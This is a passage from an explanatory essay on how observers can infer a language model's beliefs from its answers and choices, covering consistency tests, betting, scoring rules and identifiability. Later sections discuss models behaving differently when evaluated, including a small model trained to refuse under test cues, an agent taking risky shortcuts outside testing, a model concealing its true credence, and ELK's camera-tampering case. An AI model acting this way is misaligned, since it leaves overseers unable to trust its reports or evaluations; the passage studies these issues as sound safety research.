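These conditions describe an agent that is nearly rational. A perfectly rational agent would always take the option with the highest expected utility, but real choices vary. Yamin and colleagues assume an agent that sets the probability λ(a) of each option a so as to maximise

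Σ λ(a) × (expected utility of a) − C(λ)

The agent uses its credence to calculate the expected utilities. C is a convex function that typically penalizes choosing one option every time. With a common choice of C, the agent picks the better of two options 73% of the time if that option's expected utility is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. The observer doesn't need to know the utilities or C, but both must be the same in every case.

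They prove in Proposition 5 that sufficiency and monotonicity both hold exactly when some agent of this kind, with the reports as its credences, could produce the same combinations of reports, choices and outcomes equally often. To show that the two conditions are enough, they construct an agent that takes each report as its credence and makes each choice as often as the model did after that report. Monotonicity guarantees that some utilities and C would make these frequencies optimal. Sufficiency guarantees that an agent choosing from the report alone would reproduce the observed link between choices and outcomes.

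A model that passes therefore can't be distinguished, on these three quantities, from an agent that believes its own reports. This doesn't prove the reports are sincere, since a model that systematically distorted them all could also pass. Failure is more informative because it shows that the model isn't a near-rational agent whose credences equal its reports.

### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged whether patients had structural heart disease, whether survey respondents had diabetes or prediabetes, whether children had a fever, and whether crying infants had colic. The data for the first two tasks came from real patients and respondents, and the data for the other two came from probability networks built by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions.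 The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 pairings of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how much the failures mattered, the researchers predicted the true outcome from the report alone, then from the report and the choice together. The table shows how much adding the choice reduced the prediction's squared error. A negative figure means it increased the error.

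| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Colic | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

Only eight of these improvements are clearly above zero. For heart disease, every model's choices contained information that was missing from its reports. For diabetes, only Llama's choices contained a useful amount of such information.

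We should expect even a sincere model to fail the test sometimes, because the test treats each report as an exact credence. When the researchers repeated the same question about the same case, the reports had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A model whose credence is 20% for one patient and 40% for another may therefore report 30% for both. Its choices also depend on those credences, with some noise, so they can add information that the reports lack even when the reports are sincere. Rounding has the same effect. The latent-credence model allows for such noise. When Smolin and Wilder applied the sufficiency test to credences inferred from many answers, the remaining dependence was typically small for capable models. They used newer models and different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to less noise.

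The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 pairings, the average d clearly rose at every step where the model's choices changed. Six more were consistent with an average that never fell but may have stayed flat, and one, Llama on fever, violated the condition. On colic, Llama had the widest margin of any pairing on monotonicity, but it also had the strongest dependence between choices and outcomes after accounting for the reports. A report can therefore be a good guide to a model's choices and still omit much of the information behind them.

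### Why recalibration does not help

All 16 pairings still failed after Yamin and colleagues adjusted the reports to test whether miscalibration alone explained the failures. They used isotonic regression, which replaces each report with a figure closer to how often similar cases turned out positive, without reversing the order of any two reports.

The example of the 200 patients shows why. The stated probabilities were already calibrated, but the model's choices still separated patients who had received the same number. Recalibration gives patients with the same stated probability the same new one, so it can't separate them. It can also merge groups that had different numbers. If patients given 30% turn out to be ill more often than those given 40%, isotonic regression assigns both groups the same probability. Choices that still differ between the groups then reveal more than the recalibrated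 number does. This may partly explain why the measured dependence rose in 15 of the 16 pairings.

Whether the reports obey the rules of probability doesn't show whether they explain the model's choices either. The model in the example could report a 70% chance that each patient is healthy, which is consistent with its 30% for "ill", and its choices would still reveal more than its reports. A model whose reports for "ill" and "healthy" sum to 110% might base every decision on its report for "ill" and pass both tests.

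Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities of disease obeyed the law of total probability, as Potash did. The models' discrepancies were usually much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well when the researchers compared reports with choices did not necessarily do well on this test, so an observer needs separate tests to learn whether reports fit together and whether they guide decisions.

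### Bets against a model's own forecast

Betting gives a more direct comparison, because the odds determine which side a given credence favours. Suppose a model puts an event at 60% while a market prices it at 45%. A ticket that costs 45 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens is worth 60 cents to the model, so it should bet on "yes". To maximise its expected money, it should stake everything. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should stake a fraction

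(p − m)/(1 − m)

where p is its credence and m the market price. This formula, called the Kelly criterion, gives 0.15/0.55, or $27 out of $100.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They obtained each model's probability, both as a stated number and from token probabilities. They then showed it the market price, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it which of the two goals to pursue. None of the seven models bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT-4o models bet against that side more often than not. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bets than not betting would have been.

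Each model chose much the same sides under both goals, so the bets weren't random. Most of the models were also able to bet. When Pal and colleagues offered them mispriced bets on a fair coin, six of the seven always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and the two Gemini 2.5 models also staked the right amount. One coin prompt mistakenly gave $13.30 as the Kelly stake in an example where the correct amount is $40, so the direction of the bets is better evidence than their size.

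Even the direction of a bet is open to some doubt. The models gave their probabilities before seeing the market price, which is also evidence. A model that moved its estimate partway towards the price should bet less, but still on the same side. If it accepted the price completely, it would have no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt required it to bet. The sample prompt also illustrates the Kelly criterion only with a bet on "yes", which may have biased some models towards "yes". I expect these features of the test to account for some of the contradictions, but they don't easily explain a model that bets against its own forecast most of the time.

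Good calibration did not predict consistent betting. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between calibration and how closely a model's bets matched its beliefs ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the goal and on how the researchers measured belief. With so few models, these figures rule out little more than a strong positive relationship. The models are also old. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models accepted and declined bets much as their latent credences predicted, although those bets had no market price.

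### Standing by an answer under challenge

A model also makes a choice when a user disputes its answer. It can stand by the answer or defer to the user, and it should stand by confident answers at least as often as uncertain ones. Pal and colleagues tested this with questions about code, obscure facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. After each answer, they sent a challenge such as "Are you sure your answer to the initial question is correct?" They measured the model's confidence separately, from token probabilities or from the share of 100 repeated answers that agreed with the original. A version of this work also appeared as *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*

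The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model stood firm. A score of +1 means the model stood firm more often in each group than in the one below it. A stubborn model and a compliant one can both score +1, so, like the monotonicity test, this measure doesn't require assuming a particular preference.

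When Pal and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities, the average scores were 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 0.04. On obscure facts it scored −0.89, meaning it abandoned its answers more readily when it was more confident. But when they measured confidence by repeated sampling, Llama scored 0.64 on the same questions. An apparent conflict between belief and action may therefore come from a poor measure of the belief.

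Newer models still vary greatly in how often they abandon a correct answer when challenged. *Who Flips?* tested seven frontier models by following each correct answer with a coherent argument for a wrong option. Depending on the model, they switched 17.5% to 97.3% of the time. These rates alone don't show inconsistency, because a good argument is a reason to lose confidence. To judge consistency, an observer would have to know whether the models kept the answers they had been surest of.

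Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, studied a similar choice without any challenge. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran measured how often a shown answer had a higher rating than a withheld one, and how often a correct answer had a higher rating than a wrong one. In four models that answered without reasoning, the first figure was typically 13 percentage points higher than the second. For confidence based on token probabilities, the typical gap was 2 points.

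The ratings could still be beliefs despite this gap. If a model shows an answer whenever its credence is high enough, even a very inaccurate credence will predict that decision well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. Kumaran concludes that the ratings reflect a readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of whether it is right. They could instead reflect a sincere belief with errors that the token probabilities don't share. Either way, the token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did, so the models had relevant information that they didn't report.

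### Why incentives are hard to use

The squared-error payment described earlier is a proper scoring rule, because a person maximises it on average by reporting their real credence. But *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) points out that these rules assume risk neutrality, meaning that each extra point is worth as much as the last. The table shows three credences that would all lead to a report of 80% under this payment.

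| How the agent values a score of s | Credence behind a report of 80% |
|---|---|
| √s, so each extra point matters less | 87% |
| s, so each point matters equally | 80% |
| s², so each extra point matters more | 60% |

A researcher who knew how someone valued the score could adjust the payment to compensate. Carvalho shows that this adjustment isn't enough for people who also overweight some probabilities when they choose. With a language model, nobody knows which row of the table applies, or whether the model values the points at all, so Yamin and colleagues make no assumption about preferences.

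In one prompt, the researchers told the models that squared error would determine their score, which should encourage honesty in a risk-neutral agent that wants a good score. The probabilities reported by GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 differed from those under the ordinary prompt by no more than random variation would explain, while Llama's differed by about 22 percentage points. The stability of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 is hard to interpret, because we'd expect it both from models that were already honest and from models that ignored the incentive.

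A rule that rewards a different answer could help to separate these explanations. If the penalty is the absolute error, an agent with credence p that reports x expects to lose

p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x

At a credence of 0.3, the expected loss is smallest at x = 0. A model that still reported 30% would not be minimising the stated penalty, either because it ignored the rule or because it preferred to be honest. An observer then couldn't conclude that the squared-error rule was what made the model's reports honest.

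Other evidence suggests that stated penalties have little effect on many models' decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) let models answer or abstain, with 1 point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a loss of 0.1 to 100 points for an error. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of 91%. Neither the models' stated confidence nor how often they answered changed much as the penalty rose. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, they made the best choice given their own stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

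GPT-5.6 Terra closely followed the cost ratios in Smolin and Wilder's prompts, so stronger models may respond better. But following an instruction about costs doesn't show that a model cares about them.

Developers can instead build the scoring rule into training, where it works whether or not the model already acts to maximise its score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward that combines a bonus for a correct answer with a penalty based on a proper scoring rule. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the actual chance that the answer is correct. The reward therefore encourages calibration, which can differ from sincerity. If a model has a credence of 90% in answers that are right only 60% of the time, reporting 60% gives the highest expected reward. Training might lower the credence as well, or change only the report.

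Such training also requires outcomes that someone can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about a model's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. A model that gives the answers its evaluators would judge true earns the same rewards throughout training as an honest model, but the two could differ on questions the evaluators can't check.

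## When behaviour determines a belief and when it does not

An observer's questions, like training feedback, can fail to distinguish between models with different beliefs. The observer therefore needs to know in advance which differences in belief would show up in the answers.

### Answers that leave a range of credences

Let θ be a full description of what the observer can't see: the model's credences, its preferences, and the way it turns them into answers. Each θ implies a probability for every possible answer to every query the observer can make. Let P(θ) be the collection of these probabilities. Two descriptions θ and θ′ are observationally equivalent if P(θ) = P(θ′). A credence is identifiable if it has the same value in every description observationally equivalent to the true one, even if those descriptions differ in other ways.

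If the equivalent descriptions contain different credences, those credences form the identified set. In an earlier example, a model accepts a bet that gains r points if a patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point otherwise, but only when r exceeds 3. If the model counts each lost point κ times, its credence p satisfies

p/(1 − p) = κ/3

An observer who knows only that κ lies between 1 and 2 can conclude that p lies between 0.25 and 0.40. The observer needs a different kind of question or another assumption to narrow that range.

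### The scale of a credence

In the latent-credence model, each question j has a response curve F(j, z), which gives the chance of a "yes" when the hidden credence is z. Take any strictly increasing function h and let w = h(z). If we replace each curve by

G(j, w) = F(j, h⁻¹(w))

then G(j, w) equals F(j, z) for every case and question, so no answer changes. For example, h might multiply all odds by four. A credence of 0.25 then becomes 0.57, and a decision threshold of 20% becomes 50%. With a slope of 3, the model says yes 70% of the time under either description. Its decisions determine the order of the cases, but not the numbers attached to them.

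Smolin and Wilder fix the numbers by assuming that stated probabilities equal the credence on average. The thresholds in their prompts also constrain the numbers. In their formula for unfamiliar framings, the log-odds of a "yes" equal a constant α plus a multiple of the gap between the log-odds of z and those of the prompt's threshold. Stretching the log-odds of z would worsen the fit because the thresholds are fixed, but we could still add a constant to the log-odds of z and change α to compensate. To rule that out without relying on stated probabilities, we would have to assume that α is zero, so that the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" exactly when its credence equals the threshold. We could then compare its reports with the inferred credences. But if the reports were lower, we couldn't tell whether the model understates its credences or reports them sincerely and tends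 to act even when they are somewhat below the threshold.

The sufficiency and monotonicity tests don't settle the scale either. Suppose a model halves the odds whenever it reports a probability of disease, so that credences of 20%, 50% and 80% become reports of 11%, 33% and 67%. The model passes the sufficiency test because each report corresponds to exactly one credence, so if its choices add no information about the outcome once we know its credence, they add none once we know its report. It passes the monotonicity test because a higher report always means a higher credence, so choices that shift in one direction with the credence shift in the same direction with the report.

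The equivalence result for these tests implies that some near-rational agent believes the shaded reports. Suppose the model considers a missed case twice as bad as a needless screening. It screens patients when its credence exceeds 1/3, but it reports a credence of 1/3 as 20%. An agent that believed those reports and considered a missed case four times as bad as a needless screening would report and screen in the same way. We couldn't distinguish the two even if we knew which patients were ill. If half the patients with a report of 33% have the disease, the model may be shading well-calibrated credences or sincerely reporting credences that are too low.

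Checking a model's reports against the rules of probability can reveal some shading. Suppose half of all patients carry a certain marker, and the model's credence in disease is 80% for carriers and 20% for everyone else. Its credence for a patient of unknown marker status should then be 50%. If the model halves the odds before reporting, it reports 67%, 11% and 33%. These reports are incoherent because the third should be the average of the first two, which is 39%. However, if the model also claimed that only 40% of patients carry the marker, the weighted average would be 0.4 × 67% + 0.6 × 11%, or 33%. Its reports would then be coherent, but they would imply less disease in the population than the model believes there is. An observer could detect this only by knowing how common the marker really is.

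### Stakes that depend on the truth

Preferences can hide a credence even when we observe every possible bet. Suppose a model is indifferent between a bet on an event E and a bet against E with the same prize. If the prize is worth the same to it either way, its credence in E is 0.5. But if the prize is worth four times as much when E is false, indifference requires

p × 1 = (1 − p) × 4

which gives a credence of 0.8. A bet against the disease exposed the loss-averse model in the first section, but here the observer has already offered bets in both directions.

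An agent values a bet by multiplying its credence in each state of the world by the utility of the prize in that state, then adding up the results. Its choices reveal only the products. If we replace the credences p(s) with any other credences q(s) that are never zero, and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s), every product stays the same, and so does the agent's ranking of bets. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility.

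Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, illustrates how behaviour can fail to determine a belief with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She would lose $10,000 if he recovered and gain $90,000 if he didn't. If a dollar were worth the same to her in both cases, she would have to be 90% confident that he will recover. But she could also be indifferent if she were only 10% confident and a dollar were worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered.

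Leonard Savage, whose theory derives beliefs from choices, discussed a similar example in letters with Robert Aumann. Savage admitted the problem was serious but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Edi Karni and others have since proposed solutions, but many need data that are hard to collect. Some require people to choose between bets under hypothetical probabilities, and one approaches the true belief only as the stakes grow without limit.

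The problem doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict bets, because all the equivalent descriptions predict the same bets. Some theorists therefore treated equal stakes as a harmless convention. Tsakas replies that people often want to know beliefs for other purposes. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants a forecast, and cares little whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly, a hospital could predict a model's screening decisions without knowing its credences, but someone investigating whether the model lied about a patient could not rely on a convention to determine them.

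The observer must also limit what preferences can depend on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* lets the value of an action depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on the rest of the patient's description. Without this limit, we could explain any set of decisions by saying that the model prefers to screen exactly the patients it screened, without attributing to it any belief about disease. The paper therefore counts whatever in the model's choices predicts illness as part of its belief. This is a choice about how to define "belief", because no observation could distinguish such a belief from a preference that happened to track illness.

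### Measuring a belief through a proxy

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, avoids asking about the event that matters to the person. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no further reason to care which one he got. Her bets on that question, made separately for each outcome, therefore reveal her beliefs about it. Suppose they show that she would be 80% confident he had the drug if he recovered, and 40% confident if he didn't. If q is her credence that he will recover during the trial, then

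0.80q + 0.40(1 − q) = 0.50

so q is 0.25. This figure includes the possible benefit of the drug. Her credence that he both gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, and the placebo has a probability of 0.50, so her credence in recovery given the placebo is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. Since she expects nothing from the placebo, 10% is also her credence without the trial.

The method assumes that she doesn't care about the proxy once she knows the outcome, that some result of the proxy would leave her original belief unchanged, and that she accepts the announced 50%. Tsakas proves that, under these assumptions, her choices determine her belief exactly when the proxy is informative enough. With two outcomes, this means that her 80% and 40% must differ. Her choices can confirm that they differ. They can't confirm the other assumptions, but they can sometimes refute them. Tsakas compares the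 proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which lets the researcher replace an implausible assumption with one chosen to be plausible.

An observer could use the kidney marker in the same way, by telling the model that half of all patients carry it and then asking how likely patients with and without the disease are to carry it. The model that halves its odds would answer 80% and 20%, provided it distorts only its stated probability of disease. Solving 0.80q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.50 for q, the model's real credence in the disease, gives 50% rather than the 33% it reports.

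But the result is sensitive to errors. If the model answered 30% instead of 20%, the estimate would fall to 40%. With a weaker marker, for which the right answers were 55% and 45%, raising the second answer by five points would cut the estimate from 50% to zero. Repeated reports in the medical tasks described earlier had a standard deviation of about ten points, so the observer would need a strongly informative proxy and many repetitions. The calculation also assumes that the model's answers obey the law of total probability, and many models' answers do not.

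Tsakas also suggests a proxy that would be easy to put in a prompt. The wife learns that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, but the doctor may be a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. The chance that the doctor is an expert has to be 50% after she hears the prediction. If she thinks recovery is unlikely, a prediction of recovery is evidence that the doctor is a charlatan, so choosing between an expert and a charlatan by coin toss beforehand would leave the chance below 50%.

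### Agents whose irrationality is also unknown

So far, we have assumed an agent that pursues its goals in a roughly sensible way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. Even an observer who knows the agent's behaviour perfectly cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that produces that behaviour from it. The simplest such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

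Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours such cases rather than ruling them out. Once we have described an agent's behaviour, it takes little more to say that the agent wants nothing and just behaves that way, or that it wants to do exactly what it does at every step. A realistic account of a person is longer because it has to specify their biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate more than for wine. For any realistic account, there is also an almost equally simple one in which the agent wants the opposite and always chooses badly.

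Every reward certainly has some planner that fits it, but the claim about simplicity is less secure. It depends on which programming language we use to measure the length of an explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture, with informal support, that realistic accounts are more complex. Their paper is about goals rather than beliefs, but the same reversal works for beliefs. A model with a credence of 0.9 in disease that acts on its beliefs behaves like one with a credence of 0.1 that acts against them.

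Testing predictions on new questions gives evidence against only some of these explanations. If we say that a model wants to do whatever it has done so far, we can't predict its next choice, so successful predictions from a latent credence count against that explanation. But the mirror image makes the same predictions as the original for every question, including new ones. To exclude it, we need an assumption about what counts as reasonable behaviour or plausible goals, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Smolin and Wilder make one when they require that a "yes" become more likely as credence rises.

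### Recovering hidden verdicts from three questions

The mirror image also appears when beliefs are yes or no. Suppose a model holds each of many propositions either true or false, and the observer asks several yes-or-no questions about each one. The observer doesn't know the share t of propositions the model holds true. The observer also doesn't know two chances for each question: the chance of a "yes" when the model holds the proposition true, and the chance of a "yes" when it holds the proposition false.

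With two questions, there are five unknowns, but the frequencies of the four answer patterns supply only three independent numbers because they must sum to 1. With three questions, there are seven unknowns, and the eight answer patterns supply seven independent numbers. Equal counts don't guarantee a unique solution, but *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) uses a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to show that three questions are enough except in special cases, up to swapping the labels "true" and "false". This result requires the answers to be independent once we know the hidden verdict.

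We can see how this works with three invented questions, for a model that holds 30% of the propositions true.

| Question | "Yes" if held true | "Yes" if held false | Difference, J | "Yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 41% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 38% |
| C | 70% | 20% | 0.5 | 35% |

The observer sees only the last column and how often the answers occur together. If the hidden verdict is the only reason that they go together, the covariance between A and B is

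c(AB) = v × J(A) × J(B), where v = t(1 − t)

and the same holds for the other pairs. Here the covariances are 0.0882 for A and B, 0.0735 for A and C, and 0.0630 for B and C. The observer also takes each answer's deviation from its average, multiplies the three deviations together for each proposition, and averages the products. The result is

T = v(1 − 2t) × J(A) × J(B) × J(C)

or 0.01764 in the example. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, use these equations for three language models that judge whether an AI agent succeeded at a task. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances removes every J:

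T²/(c(AB) × c(AC) × c(BC)) = (1 − 2t)²/v = 1/v − 4

The left side is 0.762, so v is 0.21, and t is either 0.3 or 0.7. The observer can then find J(A) from

J(A)² = c(AB) × c(AC)/(v × c(BC)) = 0.49

If J(A) is 0.7, t is 0.3 and we recover the table. If J(A) is −0.7, t is 0.7 and the model says "yes" more often to propositions it holds false than to those it holds true. Both solutions produce the same answers. With only A and B, we could not even narrow t to two values. For example, a model that held half the propositions true would give the same data if it said "yes" to A for 71% of those it held true and 11% of the others, and to B for about 67% and 9%.

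The recovery fails if the model's verdict doesn't affect its answers to one of the questions, or if the model gives every proposition the same verdict. Otherwise, the observer only has to decide which label goes with which verdict. Some probes trained without labelled examples have the same ambiguity. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) resolves it for repeated judgments by assuming that a model accepts correct items more often than incorrect ones. This is weaker than assuming that the model is usually right about both kinds. One small model accepted 78.6% of incorrect answers and about 88% of correct ones, so a majority vote would usually have accepted both. The assumption still gives the right labels, although such a small difference makes it hard to tell whether any one answer is correct.

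### When questions share more than a verdict

The calculation assumes that the answers are related only through the hidden verdict. Suppose questions A and B share a phrase that makes the model more likely to say yes to some propositions and less likely to say yes to others, whatever its verdict. If this adds 0.06 to the covariance between their answers, the observer will get these results.

| Quantity | True value | Recovered value |
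|---|---|---|
| Share held true | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| J for question A | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| J for question B | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| J for question C | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The observer would trust A and B too much because they agree with each other, and would distrust C, the only question without the shared phrase. The recovered values fit the observed frequencies perfectly, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the data. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the three-judge method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent on one another.

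A fourth question allows a partial check, because it supplies 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns. If the answers are independent given the verdict, then

c(AB) × c(CD) = c(AC) × c(BD) = c(AD) × c(BC)

A phrase shared by only two of the four questions would break these equalities, but an influence that affected all four equally might not. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) describes independent errors as an untestable assumption and warns that a shared base model or prompt template is likely to violate it. When an observer questions a single model, every answer comes from the same base model. Graded credences also make independence unlikely. Among propositions the model leans towards accepting, those with a credence of 95% will tend to get more yeses on every question than those at 60%, so the answers will be correlated even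 within that group.

If errors can be related in any way, we can't learn anything from repeated questions about the share of statements a model holds true. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this for a hidden yes-or-no fact that a language model classifies, and the same mathematics applies to a hidden verdict. The pattern of answers could be the same whether the fact is true or false, so any share from 0 to 1 fits. Assuming that true items get at least as many yeses as false ones doesn't help, because the numbers could still be equal. If a method always gives an interval, and the interval includes the right share at least 95% of the time whatever the truth, then it must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

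Chen and colleagues use cases with known answers to recover some information. Suppose these cases show that a question gets a "yes" for at least 80% of true items and a "no" for at least 70% of false ones. If 41% of all answers are "yes", the share of true items is at most 0.41/0.80, or 51%, and at least (0.41 + 0.70 − 1)/0.70, or 16%. These limits hold however the errors are related. To apply them to beliefs, the observer would need propositions for which the model's belief is already known. Researchers can try to create such beliefs, known as implanted beliefs, by training a model to accept a false claim, but the limits are valid only if the model treats its other beliefs in the same way as the implanted ones.

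### Queries nobody has tried

A credence that explains every tested answer may still fail to predict the next one. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes this argument about a model's goals and norms, and uses "normative indistinguishability" for cases where different goals or norms produce identical behaviour under evaluation. Its theorem assumes that an evaluation covers finitely many interactions, that the model can respond to cues that it is being evaluated, and that two hypotheses about the model agree on everything tested but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the evaluation can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

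The conclusion is correct, but it follows from the assumption that the hypotheses agree on everything tested, whether or not the model can recognise an evaluation. For example, a model might have stable credences about kidney disease but act inconsistently on questions about rare infections, without any sign that it was being tested. If the observer asked only about kidneys, its answers would match those of a model that was consistent about both. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how likely such a pair of models is, which the observer needs to know.

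Santos-Grueiro shows in two ways that such pairs can exist. In a simulated grid with deadly lava, the test layouts always had visible guardrails, while layouts in normal use had them only half the time. One agent consistently avoided the lava, and another took risky shortcuts when it saw few guardrails. Each failed in fewer than 0.01% of test runs. In normal use, the first failed in 0.02% of runs and the second in 48%. But Santos-Grueiro specified the second agent's rule in advance, so the simulation doesn't show that training would produce such an agent.

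The other demonstration used Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Santos-Grueiro trained it to output a refusal label when the system prompt indicated an evaluation and a compliance label when it indicated deployment. With the exact prompts from training, it chose the right label every time. With reworded prompts, it gave the refusal label in 458 of 1,440 evaluation cases and 501 of 1,440 deployment cases, and the compliance label only once. Most of the remaining outputs contained neither label. The model had evidently learned to respond to particular wording rather than to evaluation in general, and an evaluator who reworded the system prompt would probably have noticed something odd. The experiment shows that behaviour can depend on a cue that tests always contain, but also that paraphrasing can expose a crude version of this dependence.

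A more useful result in the same paper limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. The limit depends on how well one could tell from the model's input whether it is being tested. Suppose testing and use are equally likely, and the best possible guess from the input would be right 60% of the time. The chance of any given answer can then differ by at most about 20 percentage points between testing and use. If the input gives no information about which it is, the chances must be equal. An observer could meet this condition by drawing test queries at random from those the model receives in use, with the same surrounding text. If 300 such queries produced no contradiction between report and choice, we could be 95% confident that contradictions occur in fewer than 1% of queries, though a contradiction that occurred once in 10,000 queries would probably still be missed.

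Often the observer can't sample from real use and has to allow for cases the tests miss. Ameur and colleagues give an example with no usable information about a judge's accuracy on 20% of an agent's attempts. Successes among the other attempts make up 44.5% of all attempts. Any number of the remaining 20% could have succeeded, so the overall success rate lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from the shorter attempts gave 43.1%, which is below the possible range. An observer could use the same reasoning to estimate how often a model acts on its credences, and the resulting range would be at least as wide as the share of untested cases.

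The alternative is to assume that the model treats untested queries like tested ones. Smolin and Wilder's successful predictions in new domains and framings make this more plausible for strong models. Each such test can refute the assumption for one more kind of query but can't confirm it for the kinds still untested. The table lists this and the other assumptions an observer may need.

| Ambiguity | Assumption that removes it | Can outputs check the assumption? |
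|---|---|---|
| Scale | Reports equal credences on average | Only together with another assumption, such as that the model uses the thresholds it is given |
| Preferences | The stakes are the same whether or not the proposition is true | Not from bets on the proposition |
| Preferences, using a proxy | The model accepts the proxy's known probability, has no stakes in it once the truth is known, and would keep its original belief after some result | Outputs can sometimes refute these conditions but can't confirm them |
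| Unknown irrationality | The model acts on its beliefs in a roughly rational way | Outputs can refute particular versions but can't exclude the mirror image |
| Labels | "Yes" is more likely when the model holds the proposition true | No, because swapping the labels changes no answer |
| Shared errors | Answers are independent given the hidden verdict | Not with three questions, and only partly with four or more |
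| Coverage | The model treats untested queries like tested ones | Only by testing more of them |

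## How a model can mislead an observer who sees only answers

In the cases so far, the model has not hidden its beliefs, and the observer has mainly lacked the right questions or assumptions. A model that hides its beliefs could mislead the observer even if all its answers were consistent.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.70 that a patient has kidney disease but answers every question as if its credence were 0.20. It reports 20% for the disease and 80% for its absence. It declines a bet on the disease at 2 to 1, and it advises against screening when missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. After a positive result on a test that triples the odds, it reports 43%, as Bayes' rule requires from a starting point of 20%. An honest model with a credence of 0.20 would give the same answers, so no test of coherence can distinguish the two.

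Asking more questions only makes the observer more confident in the wrong number. Averaging shrinks the standard error but leaves the estimate near 20%, just as it fails to remove a shift shared by every wording. A latent credence fitted to the answers would also predict the model's next decision well, because the model bases all of them on a single number, 0.20.

To say that this model is lying, an interpretationist would need some behaviour that a credence of 0.70 explains better than 0.20 does, such as the plans the model makes when it has no reason to mislead anyone. If the model would act on 0.20 in every situation, an interpretationist would say that 0.20 is its belief. A representationalist might still find an internal state that represents the disease as likely.

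The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* gave an early statement of the problem. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model "knows" about the tampering, but nothing in the footage reveals it. If the model answers questions by saying what a human viewer would conclude, its answers will fit the footage and one another.

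One proposed remedy is to penalise a model's reports if they help another system predict human judgments. ARC's *ELK prize results* explains that this can fail because the model could simulate a human in a disguised form that is little help in making those predictions.

### What could expose a false account

Coherence is only one of the four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein propose, and an observer can also look at how the model uses its beliefs. Suppose the model must choose which patients to scan, and it does well only if it finds most of the sick ones. If it chooses according to its real credences while reporting false ones, its choices will reveal more about who is sick than its reports do, and the sufficiency test will detect the difference. If it chooses according to the false credences, it will find fewer sick patients.

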